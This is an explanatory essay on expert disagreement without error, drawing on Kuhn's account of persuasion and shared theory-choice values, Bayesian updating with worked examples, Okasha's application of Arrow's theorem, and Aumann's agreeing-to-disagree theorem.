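# Expert disagreement that is not a mistake, and what persuasion can do before proof is possible

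## Mistakes, premises, and the meaning of proof and persuasion

Expert disagreement arises when people who know a subject well and have seen much the same evidence reach different conclusions. Philosophers, historians of science and statisticians have studied it. It is puzzling because some disputes end as soon as somebody finds an error, while others last for decades without anyone finding one.

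A disagreement over a sum ends quickly once the mistake is found. For example, two bookkeepers add 48, 67 and 85, and one gets 200 while the other gets 190. When they check the column together, they find that the units come to 20, and the bookkeeper who got 190 sees that she carried a 1 instead of a 2 and admits the mistake.

In the late eighteenth century, chemists disagreed about what happens when something burns. One theory held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier's theory held that they combine with oxygen. Thomas Kuhn pointed out in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that each theory fitted experience better in a different area. Everyone granted that the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had scarcely tried to explain. But only the phlogiston theory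 could account for why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Both sides wanted a theory that matched observation, but they still had to decide which observations mattered more. Kuhn claimed that chemists could differ about that without violating any criterion they shared.

The losing side had asked a sensible question. Kuhn (1962) noted that for a long time nineteenth-century chemists no longer faulted theories for failing to explain the qualities of compounds, but that twentieth-century chemists took up such questions again, with great success, with the help of quantum mechanics.

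To distinguish the two disputes, "mistake" needs a narrow meaning. Here it means an error that breaks a rule or contradicts a fact both parties already accept, and that either could find by checking. The bookkeeper made one. A chemist who held on to phlogiston was wrong about fire, but he did not make a mistake in this sense, because checking his steps against the agreed rules would not have exposed the error. He and Lavoisier disagreed about a premise, which is a starting assumption of an argument. A premise can be about facts, causes, the future, definitions or values.

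### Kuhn's argument about proof

Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist and became a historian and philosopher of science. His 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes long periods in which a scientific field works within one "paradigm", a shared body of theory, method and model solutions, broken by revolutions in which a new paradigm replaces the old. Kuhn wrote that no proof can settle a contest between paradigms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, many philosophers objected because they regarded following rules as essential to rationality, so the claim that scientists choose theories without such rules seemed to them to imply that science is irrational. Kuhn replied in a Postscript dated 1969.

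In a logical or mathematical proof, the parties agree on their premises and rules of inference at the start. If they later disagree about the conclusion, they can check each step against that agreement until one of them has to concede a mistake, which makes the other's proof compelling. But they may instead discover that they differ about what a rule means or how it applies, so their earlier agreement was not enough to support a proof. Neither then has a mistake to concede. The debate is now about premises, and the parties have to rely on what Kuhn calls "persuasion as a prelude to the possibility of proof".

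Kuhn calls persuasion a "prelude" because it comes before proof and does not replace it for good. A proof compels only people who grant its premises, so someone has to win agreement on the premises first. Kuhn's example is the moving earth. Part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth" was a fixed position, so an argument from planetary motions to a moving earth could not begin to convince them until they gave up that meaning.

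Proof is an argument or test that compels agreement from anyone who accepts the shared premises and rules. Outside mathematics, it means a decisive test. Persuasion is changing someone's view with reasons they could reject without making a mistake. Those reasons can still be good. Kuhn complained that critics misread him as saying that scientists choose theories for personal and subjective reasons. He held that there are good reasons for being persuaded, and that they are ultimately decisive for the scientific community.

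Kuhn is not entirely clear about how long a person may reasonably resist a new theory. In the Postscript he wrote that as arguments accumulate and the theory meets successive challenges, only blind stubbornness can in the end account for resistance. Yet he also held that a historian can find people who resisted unreasonably long, such as Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, but no point at which their resistance became illogical. The two statements are compatible if being unreasonable is a matter of degree, with no exact point at which it begins. But Kuhn then has no way to tell a patient dissenter from a stubborn one during the dispute, when the distinction would be useful.

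### Two reasons why proof may be missing

Proof may be missing because the decisive evidence is not yet available, or because the parties do not agree on what would count as decisive. The two situations look identical from outside, but waiting for evidence makes sense only when the parties already agree on the test.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin gives two contrasting examples in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*. The discovery of X-rays upset what physicists expected of their cathode-ray equipment, and Kuhn counted it as a revolution for that reason, but nobody disputed how to test whether X-rays were real. The Aristotelians and the followers of Galileo, however, disagreed about methods. The Galileans relied on idealised cases, measurement and mathematics in ways that the Aristotelians thought illegitimate. A new measurement could not settle the dispute, because part of the dispute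 was whether such measurements should settle these questions. McMullin calls this a "deep" revolution and estimates that it took a century and a half, from Copernicus to Newton.

Kuhn reports that many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it implied that a theory of motion could simply record that bodies attract each other, without explaining the cause. More accurate predictions of the planets' positions would not have answered that objection.

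Many disputes fall between these examples. McMullin thinks Priestley and Lavoisier applied the same sorts of criteria and may only have weighted them differently, so they could have agreed on the result of every experiment and still disagreed about the theory. He also objects that Kuhn drew too sharp a line between revolutions and ordinary research. Specialists disagree deeply about what caused the Cretaceous extinction, or where the moon came from, though neither field is undergoing a revolution. McMullin prefers to place disputes on a spectrum of intractability, and he seems to be right.

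One can roughly place a dispute on that spectrum by asking each side, before the next result comes in, which result would change its mind. If both name the same experiment, they are waiting for evidence. If one side says that no experiment of that sort could bear on the matter, they disagree about premises and will probably interpret the result differently.

### What "resolved" can mean

People who ask whether a dispute can be resolved may have any of three outcomes in mind.

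One is shared belief, where the parties end up holding the same or nearly the same view. Kuhn meant this when he described a whole profession practising under a single paradigm again.

Another is shared understanding of the difference. The parties still disagree, but each can state the other's position in terms that the other accepts, and they know which premise divides them. They may also have found a crux, a question whose answer would change a party's view on the main dispute. In his Postscript, Kuhn advises opponents who keep talking past each other to work towards this understanding as translators would. They should find the words that cause trouble, then use the vocabulary they still share to work out what the other person would see and say in a given situation. Defining the troublesome terms is not enough, he argues, because scientists learn words like "planet" and "element" partly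 from examples and cannot fully state the criteria they use. With patience, and if each can resist explaining the other's views as error or madness, they may learn to predict each other's behaviour very well. Kuhn says that translation makes persuasion easier but need not produce agreement, and that people often find it threatening.

The remaining outcome is shared action, where the parties agree on what to do without settling why. For example, two doctors who disagree about the cause of a fever may order the same blood test. Shared belief does not guarantee shared action, since two people who think a danger equally likely may differ about how much it is worth sacrificing to avoid it.

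### Bayes' rule and two experts who have not erred

The difference between a mistake and a difference of premises becomes exact once beliefs have numbers attached. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the credence that the person should hold afterwards. It is easiest to use with odds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines as the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 10% is odds of 1:9, and 50% is 1:1. The rule is then a multiplication:

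odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a scanner looks for hidden cracks in bridges. It sounds an alarm on 80% of cracked bridges and 20% of uncracked ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4.

Two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is cracked. The sceptical one, who knows how rarely bridges of this design crack, starts at odds of 1:9. Her colleague, who has seen the rust, starts at 1:1. The scanner sounds, and both accept the likelihood ratio of 4. Her odds become 4:9, which is a credence of 4/13, or about 31%. His become 4:1, or 80%. Neither has made a mistake, and each can check the other's arithmetic and find it correct.

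The sceptic could still make a mistake. If she accepted the likelihood ratio of 4 but stayed at 10%, her colleague could show the error by multiplying her prior odds by 4, just as addition exposed the bookkeeper's error. But this calculation can't show that her prior odds of 1:9 were a mistake. When the parties agree on both probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio, any difference that remains after they update correctly comes from their priors.

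Further alarms bring them together, provided that they are independent:

| Alarms | Sceptic's odds | Sceptic's credence | Colleague's odds | Colleague's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4:9 | 31% | 4:1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16:9 | 64% | 16:1 | 94% |
| 3 | 64:9 | 88% | 64:1 | 98% |
| 4 | 256:9 | 97% | 256:1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1024:9 | 99.1% | 1024:1 | 99.9% |

The first alarm widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 49, so two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and look further apart than before. The colleague's odds are nine times the sceptic's in every row, so the evidence never removes the difference in their starting points. It does eventually make the gap in percentage points too small to matter for most purposes.

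Most purposes include deciding what to do. If both engineers think that leaving a cracked bridge open is twice as bad as closing it, closing is the better choice once the credence that it is cracked passes 50%. After one alarm, they disagree about closing it. After two, their credences are 64% and 94%, so they agree to close it despite the 30-point gap. If they think leaving a cracked bridge open is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and they would have agreed to close it before the scan.

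The result in the table depends on conditions that real disputes often don't meet. Likelihood ratios multiply in this way only when the results are independent given each hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. If all five alarms came from one faulty sensor, they may provide little more evidence than a single alarm. Evidence also can't persuade someone who starts by giving the hypothesis a probability of exactly zero.

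The engineers must also agree on the likelihood ratio. If the sceptic believes that the scanner reacts to old paint as often as to cracks, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 for her. After a thousand alarms she will still put the probability of a crack at 10%, while her colleague will put it above 99%. They could test the scanner on steel known to be cracked and steel known to be sound. When a claim concerns something that has happened only once, or never, there are no such known cases to test.

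The phrase "if it is false" raises a further difficulty. A theory can be false in ways nobody has thought of yet, and *Inductive Logic* concedes that the probability of the evidence on all those unformulated alternatives can almost never be calculated. In practice, people compare the theories they have. Kuhn had made much the same complaint about probabilistic accounts of theory testing, which he thought hid as much as they revealed. In his view, scientists pick the most viable of the actual candidates and cannot assess how an unimagined one would have done.

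The same encyclopedia entry describes two traditions of thinking about priors. One treats them as personal degrees of belief. The other, which the entry mostly follows, treats them as arguments about plausibility, based on such things as how simple a hypothesis is and whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism. On the second account, the sceptic should explain her 1:9 prior to her colleague, and he may try to talk her out of it.

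Whether he can succeed, and whether she should let him, depends on one's view of disagreement. Kuhn held that shared epistemic values, the qualities such as accuracy and simplicity that people look for in a theory as signs of its truth, guide the choice of theory without dictating it. Bayesians hold that people who reason correctly from the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, argue over whether one body of evidence can support two answers, and over when to defer to a peer, someone as well informed and reliable on the question as oneself. Other philosophers trace the disagreement to the standard of evidence, which may depend on practical values, meaning how bad each party judges the possible outcomes to be, including the consequences of being wrong.

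## Kuhn's view: shared values guide a choice of theory without dictating it

Scientists who disagree about a theory often agree about what makes a theory good. In the 1977 essay that contains the phlogiston example, Kuhn names five qualities they agree on. He argues that two people can look for all five, reason carefully, and still choose different theories.

### The five values

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with the results of existing experiments and observations.
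- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related subjects.
- Scope: the theory explains much more than the observations it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: the theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: the theory leads to new findings, either new phenomena or unnoticed relations among known ones.

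Kuhn did not think the list was original or complete. He said he agreed entirely with the traditional view that such criteria play a vital role when scientists choose between theories. But he doubted that they could provide what some philosophers had hoped for, a rule that would take the rival theories and the evidence and return the better theory. Rudolf Carnap spent years trying to devise such a rule, and Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that the perceived failure of his project made Kuhn's doubts easier to accept. Kuhn called his criteria "values" because people who share a value can apply it differently.

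One reason they apply it differently is that the values are imprecise. Ptolemy's astronomy put a stationary earth at the centre and Copernicus's put the sun there. Which was simpler depended on the task. Working out where Mars would be on a given night took about as much calculation with either. But explaining only the general pattern, such as why planets sometimes seem to stop and go backwards, took one circle per planet with Copernicus and two with Ptolemy. Kuhn thinks this advantage was vitally important to Kepler and Galileo. He adds that it was not the kind of simplicity that came most naturally to professional astronomers, whose job was to calculate positions.

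The values also conflict. The physics of the time explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly across the sky, and it required the earth to be at rest in the centre. Consistency with that physics, taken alone, therefore favoured Ptolemy's system, while simplicity, as Kepler judged it, favoured Copernicus's. Accuracy didn't settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn concludes that if nobody had found other reasons to prefer a sun-centred system, nobody would have made those improvements, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

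Even a chemist who cared only about accuracy had a choice to make, as the phlogiston dispute showed.

Okasha argues that imprecision is a form of conflict. If "simple" has two meanings, we can replace it with two clear values, economical mathematics and easy calculation. The dispute is then about how much each should count. This works for Kuhn's example, but only once the astronomers notice that they mean different things by "simpler", which they may not do even after years of using the word.

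### Two scientists who agree on every score

Numbers make the problem easier to see, although Kuhn did not offer any. Suppose Ruth and Omar score an old theory and a new one out of ten on each value. They agree on every score but weight the values differently.

| Value | Old theory | New theory | Ruth's weight | Omar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Consistency | 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
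| Scope | 5 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fruitfulness | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each of them multiplies the marks by the weights and adds up the results. Ruth gets 2.1 + 3.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 6.9 for the old theory and 5.4 for the new one, so she keeps the old theory. Omar gets 5.2 for the old theory and 6.8 for the new one, so he switches to the new one.

Neither Ruth nor Omar has made a mistake. Reminding them that accuracy matters most would not help, because the theories are equally accurate, so any weight on accuracy adds the same amount to both totals. They mainly disagree about how bad it is that the new theory contradicts the rest of physics. Ruth thinks this is a serious fault. Omar thinks the rest of physics may need to change, and he is impressed by how many discoveries the new theory has already produced.

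New tests then lower the old theory's mark for accuracy to 4 and raise the new theory's to 10. Ruth's totals are now 6.0 for the old theory and 6.3 for the new, so she switches to the new theory too. She still cares about consistency as much as before. Omar didn't have to persuade her to change her weights, because evidence about accuracy, which they both value, was enough.

A real dispute would be less tidy than this example, because scientists would also disagree about the marks, and few could state their weights. According to McMullin, Kuhn attributed the differences between individuals to their previous experience as scientists, their philosophical views and their personalities. A scientist who has seen three exciting new theories collapse may give consistency a high weight without having decided to.

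### Persuasion, conversion and translation

Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, trace how the arguments for a theory change as it develops. At the start, the theory has solved few problems, so its supporters have to judge its promise. Kuhn says they need a kind of faith, and that sometimes they have only an aesthetic feeling, which often misleads them. But a theory needs a few such supporters to work on it until they can produce firmer arguments. Even then, he thinks, no single argument can or should persuade everyone. One scientist changes sides because of a prediction and another because of a simpler derivation.

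Those harder arguments exist only because early supporters worked on the theory without them. Omar would be one of those supporters because he gives fruitfulness a high weight. Ruth waits for the tests, but nobody can run them until someone like Omar has developed the theory far enough.

Conversion is different from persuasion. A person can learn to translate a rival theory into familiar terms, and be persuaded that it is better, without coming to think in it. McMullin quotes Kuhn's comparison with language, in which the convert has to "go native" and find himself thinking in what was once a foreign tongue. Reasons can motivate him to do this, but he can't do it by deciding to. In the Postscript, Kuhn mentions physicists who met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age and accepted the new theory, but never felt at home in it and could not easily use it in their own research.

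This distinction separates two reasons an argument may seem to fail. The listener may think it is weak, or may accept it but go on working as before out of habit. More arguments may help in the first case, but probably only practice can change the habit.

Translation is meant to help earlier, when the parties can't yet understand what they disagree about. Patton, in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, discusses Kuhn's example of the laymen who laughed at Einstein because space could not be "curved". By "space" they meant something flat and unaffected by matter, and in that sense they had a point. Patton suggests that telling them space is curved would be useless. She would instead ask them to set aside what they mean by the word, suppose that matter affects the geometry of the physical universe, and then see which problems about gravity become easier.

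Kuhn tried something similar in his dispute with the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by testing theories severely and rejecting those that fail. Kuhn's paper opens Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume based on a 1965 London conference. He observes that he and Popper use the same historical facts and often give nearly identical answers to questions about them, yet see different pictures, like two people looking at a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. He asks how he can show Popper the rabbit when Popper already knows everything he could point to.

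Kuhn's solution is to look for phrases of Popper's that he roughly agrees with but would never have used himself. One is Popper's statement that scientists put forward theories and test them. Kuhn replies that "test" covers two activities. In ordinary research, a chemist might test her guess that an unknown sample contains a certain salt. She takes current theory for granted, and if the guess fails, her colleagues blame her, not the theory. Scientists rarely test the theory itself, and when they do, the field is usually already in crisis or a rival theory has appeared. This distinction reveals a difference between the two men that the word "test" had obscured, though it does not refute Popper. They can now argue about how often scientists test their basic theories, which is partly a historical question.

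### People who never change sides

Kuhn accepts that persuasion sometimes fails permanently. He wrote that lifelong resistance to a new theory does not violate scientific standards, even in a case like Priestley's. In *Structure*, however, he also says that a man who goes on resisting after his whole profession has converted has ceased to be a scientist. These remarks are hard to reconcile. Perhaps Kuhn meant the harsher one only to describe the man's loss of membership in a profession that has moved on to problems he does not recognise, leaving open whether he is wrong.

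He also quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Patton explains that Kuhn expected younger scientists to change more readily because they had invested less in the old approach, so the reason was their position in the profession, not their age itself. If Planck was right, a profession can reach consensus without anyone persuading the people who disagreed, so a new consensus is poor evidence that the arguments convinced them.

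### Why disagreement may help a community

Kuhn thought it was fortunate that shared values leave room for different judgements. If everyone abandoned a theory at the first unexplained result, or adopted every new proposal, nobody would stay with any theory long enough to develop it. If everyone waited for certainty, nobody would develop a new theory at all. Kuhn suggested that people who weight the same values differently spread the community's risk, because some work on a new theory while others continue to improve the established one.

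Kitcher (1990) asks how a philosopher-monarch who wanted her scientists to reach the truth would divide them among competing theories. She would not want every chemist to believe in phlogiston until they all switched to Lavoisier's theory at once, because that would leave one theory neglected while the evidence was still close. For example, if ten chemists all give a new theory a 30% chance of being right, and each works on the likelier theory, nobody works on the new one.

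Kuhn's argument is good, but it supports different research projects better than it supports different beliefs. The ten chemists could agree on 30% and still send three people to work on the new theory. Rueger (1996), in *Risk and diversification in theory choice*, argues that an individual scientist can rationally work on a theory that does not yet meet the usual standards, once we account for the intellectual risk of the choice. Scientists might then spread themselves across theories without anyone organising it.

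Šešelja and Straßer similarly criticize Kuhn for tending to conflate believing that a theory is true with deciding to work on it, and for neglecting a third commitment, the view that somebody ought to work on it. Ruth could think the new theory is probably false and still vote to fund Omar. His task is much easier if he needs only money and laboratory space, because he doesn't have to convince her that he is right.

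### The charge of mob psychology

Imre Lakatos, who edited the 1970 volume with Alan Musgrave, charged that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of mob psychology. Other critics took Kuhn to mean that a scientific group cannot have any good reasons for adopting a new paradigm. Kuhn called such reports a total misunderstanding. He replied, in essence, that the five values are good reasons, even though they leave some choices open.

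Kuhn had given the critics some encouragement by asking, in *Structure*, what better criterion there could be than the decision of the scientific group. He meant that we should trust the collective judgement of people with the right training when no rule can dictate each person's choice. That is sensible advice for an outsider after the group has decided, but it doesn't help Ruth and Omar, who are members of the group and have to decide before there is a verdict.

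Critics also said that Kuhn had made theory choice a matter of taste. He answered that tastes and judgements are different. If someone says that he enjoyed a film, his friends can't argue with him unless they think he is lying, but they can dispute his judgement that it was a potboiler and ask for his reasons. Kuhn held that choosing a theory is a judgement of this kind.

But in an earlier book on the Copernican revolution, Kuhn had written that astronomers' initial choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy could only be "a matter of taste". McMullin thinks this understates the case for Copernicus. Mercury and Venus always stay close to the sun in our sky. Ptolemy could predict this only by stipulating, without explanation, that the centres of their small circles, or epicycles, always lie on the line from the earth to the sun. In Copernicus's system, they stay close to the sun because they travel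 round it inside the earth's orbit. His system also explains why Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they are opposite the sun, since the earth is then between them and the sun and therefore close to them.

Kuhn had already objected that Ptolemy's system explained these facts just as completely, though less naturally. McMullin answers that Kuhn was confusing prediction with explanation. McMullin is probably right. If so, an astronomer who preferred Copernicus in 1550 had a reason he could state and defend. A colleague could reject it without making a mistake, for instance because he considered the conflict with physics more serious.

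McMullin accepts that such reasons do not compel, but denies that this makes them irrational. He worries instead about whether the values stay the same when the theory changes. In *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that each paradigm tends to satisfy the criteria that it sets for itself. If those were the only criteria, the two sides would have nothing in common to argue from. In the later essay, he said that accuracy, scope and fruitfulness are permanent attributes of science, provided the list is kept short and the descriptions vague. Their meanings and weights change, he added, but usually later and by less than the theories do. So at any given time enough stays fixed for people to argue. McMullin points out that Kuhn asserts this stability without explaining it or examining the history of the values in any detail.

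McMullin thinks Kuhn's really radical claim is that later theories don't come closer to the truth about what exists, even though they solve more puzzles than earlier ones. Someone who accepts this can persuade a rival that a theory is more useful to work with, but not that its success is a sign of its truth. McMullin rejects Kuhn's claim, partly because he can't see why scientists would have cared so much about explanation if they only wanted better predictions.

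### Arguing about the values themselves

So far, we have taken Ruth and Omar's weights as given, but Omar might try to change Ruth's by argument. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, maintained in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists can and do argue rationally about their aims. They can show that an aim is unattainable, or that the people who profess it ignore it when they choose theories. McMullin reports that Laudan went further than Kuhn, holding that none of the values is permanently fixed and that they change for reasons.

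Laudan later proposed a way of testing such arguments. He treated a rule of method as a claim that people who follow it tend to achieve a particular goal. Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, describe how he would check the claim against the record of strategies that scientists have used. McMullin has a similar idea. He regards accurate prediction and explanation as the goals of science, and most of the other values as signs that a theory will achieve them. One can therefore ask how reliable each sign has been, and whether there is any general reason to expect it to work.

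So Omar can ask Ruth how often theories that contradicted the physics of their day later succeeded, and she can ask him how often they failed. If both weights are estimates of how well a sign predicts success, Omar or Ruth may have estimated badly. The history is unlikely to give them exact weights, because they would have to agree on which past theories resemble theirs, and forgotten failures are hard to count. The method also can't settle a dispute about the goals. McMullin says that epistemic justification doesn't directly apply to goals, although one can ask whether they are attainable or morally worth pursuing.

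Laudan also pointed out that scientists can come to agree without changing their weights, because evidence can become so one-sided that every weighting gives the same answer. A third scientist, Ines, gives consistency a weight of 0.5, accuracy 0.2, and the other values 0.1 each. After the tests that changed Ruth's mind, Ines still prefers the old theory, by 6.5 to 5.6. Then a new physics is developed that fits the new theory and raises that theory's mark for consistency from 3 to 9. The new theory now scores 10, 9, 6, 7 and 8 against the old theory's 4, 9, 5, 4 and 3. Because it matches the old theory on consistency and scores higher on the other four values, no set of weights can favour the old theory, and only someone who cared about nothing except consistency could call it a tie.

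Kuhn could accept all of this, since he never said choices stay open forever. The disagreement is about how often and how soon a theory reaches such a position. This is less likely while a theory is young. Ines also has to agree with the others about the marks.

### Arrow's theorem and the missing rule

Kuhn assumed that there are many reasonable rules for combining the values, and that nobody can show which is right. Okasha asks whether there are any. He borrows a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that take each voter's ranking of some alternatives and produce one ranking for society. Okasha replaces the voters with Kuhn's values and the alternatives with theories. Accuracy "ranks" the theories from most to least accurate, simplicity ranks them from simplest to most complicated, and so on. Arrow's four conditions then become conditions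 on a rule for choosing theories:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking however the theories rank on each value.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every value, the rule puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each value, and not on any other theory.
- Non-dictatorship: no value is such that a theory that does better on it always comes out higher overall.

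All four look reasonable. Arrow proved that when there are at least three alternatives, no rule can satisfy them all.

Majority voting among the values can fail to pick a best theory. Suppose that, from best to worst, three theories rank A, B, C for accuracy; B, C, A for simplicity; and C, A, B for scope. Then A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope, so each theory loses to another. Arrow's theorem means that a cleverer way of counting can't solve the problem.

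Having no acceptable rule for choosing a theory would be worse for science than anything Kuhn claimed. If there are too many acceptable rules, people can tolerate their differences or look for further conditions that narrow the choice, but neither response helps if there are none.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between only two theories, and Kuhn's examples usually have two. Okasha replies that scientists often compare more, as when climate researchers compare many models. A different response is to let accuracy be a dictator and use the other values only to break ties, which a strict empiricist might like. But real data contain measurement errors. A complicated curve that passes through every point also fits the errors, so it may predict new observations worse than a simple curve that misses most of the points.

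Okasha prefers a solution from another economist, Amartya Sen, who noticed that Arrow's rules use very little information. A ranking gives the order of the alternatives but not how far apart they are, and it cannot be used to compare one voter's gain with another's loss. Richer measurements make acceptable rules possible, provided they allow some comparison between voters or, in this case, between values. Knowing how far apart the alternatives are on each value separately is generally not enough.

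A weighted sum gives a definite answer only if the size of the gaps between marks is meaningful. Ruth changed sides when the old theory totaled 6.0 and the new one 6.3, with marks of 3 and 8 for fruitfulness. Okasha doubts that anyone can do more than rank theories by fruitfulness. If he is right, Ruth could have given them 3 and 4, which also put the new theory ahead. The new theory's total would then have been 5.9, and she would have kept the old one.

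Statisticians who fit curves to data sometimes have what Ruth and Omar lack, an exchange rate between simplicity and fit. They can measure simplicity by counting the adjustable numbers in the formula, called parameters, and fit by the logarithm of the probability of the data according to the best curve of that type. Under the Akaike criterion, they subtract the number of parameters from that logarithm and choose the type of curve with the higher score. A curve with an extra parameter therefore has to improve the fit by more than one unit to be chosen. Suppose that a straight line, with two parameters, has a log-probability of −50, and a parabola, with three, has −49.5. Their scores are −52 and −52.5, so the statisticians choose the line. If the parabola's log-probability were −48, it would score −51 and they would choose it instead.

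Bayes' rule is Okasha's other example. The prior and the probability of the evidence if the theory is true are both probabilities, so their actual sizes are meaningful, and Arrow's result does not apply to the rule.

With richer measurement, though, many rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions, so there is still no unique rule, as Kuhn held. Supporters of Bayes' rule and of the Akaike criterion argue that theirs is the correct one, and Okasha leaves open whether they succeed. He also allows that in the large disputes that interested Kuhn, scientists may only be able to rank theories.

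Other philosophers have tried to reduce the threat. In *Rational theory choice*, Bradley (2013) argues that a more nuanced account of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion and vindicates Kuhn. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer Kassem (2026) explores grades such as "good" or "poor", which carry more information than a ranking but are not measurements. Ruth and Omar might agree on grades more easily than on marks out of ten, but they would still have to decide whether "poor" for consistency outweighs "excellent" for fruitfulness.

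Supporters of Bayes' rule make the boldest claim to settle that kind of question, since they say the rule is the only right way to combine the two probabilities. But it does not choose the priors, and the two engineers with the cracked bridge had different priors.

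## The Bayesian view: people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree

In the cracked bridge example, the sceptical engineer started at 10% because she knew how rarely such bridges crack, and her colleague started at 50% because he had seen the rust. Both reasons are evidence that the engineers could have shared. If they would have started from the same figure without that evidence, they disagreed because they had different information, not different premises, and a conversation should bring their estimates together.

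The game theorist Robert Aumann turned this thought into a theorem. His *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, then those credences are equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that they could not believe the result when they came across the paper in 1977. Neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, whose voting theorem Okasha later applied to theory choice.

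### A common prior and common knowledge

Two people have a common prior if they would believe the same things given the same information. They may hold very different views now, as long as the difference comes entirely from their different experiences.

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This condition is stronger than it sounds. The following card game is adapted from an example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022). A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Carly learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules and want to find the probability that the card is a 1 or a 4.

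The card is the 2. Carly, who knows it is a 1 or a 2, puts the probability at 1/2. Bob, who knows it is a 1, 2 or 3, puts it at 1/3. Each can also work out the other's figure, so both know they disagree. Carly knows the card is not a 4, so Bob must be at 1/3, and Bob knows that Carly would be at 1/2 whichever pair she had.

But Bob cannot be sure that Carly knows his figure. For all he knows, the card is the 3, in which case she would think he might have seen a 4. Suppose he now says "one third" aloud. Carly learns nothing from this, but if she had known only that the card was the 3 or the 4, she would have learned that it was the 3 and dropped to zero. She says "one half" instead, so Bob can rule out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. Bob's announcement ended the disagreement even though Carly already knew what he was going to say.

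To prove the theorem, suppose that Carly's 40% credence in a claim and Bob's credence in it are both common knowledge. Take the smallest set of possibilities that they commonly know to contain the truth. Carly's information divides this set into groups, and her credence must be 40% in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. Since the claim has a probability of 40% in each group, it also has a probability of 40% in the whole set. Bob's information divides the set into different groups, but the same reasoning applies, so his credence must also equal the claim's probability in the whole set. Because they have the same prior, this probability is the same for both of them, so Bob's credence is also 40%.

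### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

Few people begin a conversation with common knowledge of each other's credences, but in 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that they can reach it by talking. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their credences, each revising in light of the other's latest announcement, the process ends in agreement after finitely many steps.

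Another of Liang's examples shows how, this time with the players taking turns. The dealer draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely. Bob learns whether the card is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Carly learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Both want to know the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. The card is actually a 1.

| Speaker | Credence announced | Cards this rules out | Cards left |
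|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Carly | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Carly | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob, who has seen {1, 2, 3}, says 1/3. He would have said the same with {4, 5, 6} but 0 with {7, 8, 9}, so both players can now rule out the 7, 8 and 9. Carly says 1/2. She would have said 0 if the card were a 5 or a 6, so they can rule those out too. Bob then says 1/3 again, which lets Carly rule out the 4, because if he had seen {4, 5, 6}, he would now know that the card was the 4 and say 1. She is left with the same three cards as Bob, so she also says 1/3.

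Neither player gave a reason or described any evidence. Each number was enough because the listener knew what the speaker might have seen and what the speaker would have said in each case. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who think the theorem has large consequences for ordinary arguments, make the general point in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015). They write that merely knowing someone's opinion gives you a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

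That is true in the card game, but an expert who hears "about a third" from a colleague usually has only a vague idea of what would have made him say "a half". The theory deals with this by including people's states of mind among the possibilities the prior covers. Real people would then have to reason about each other in that much detail, which is a lot to expect.

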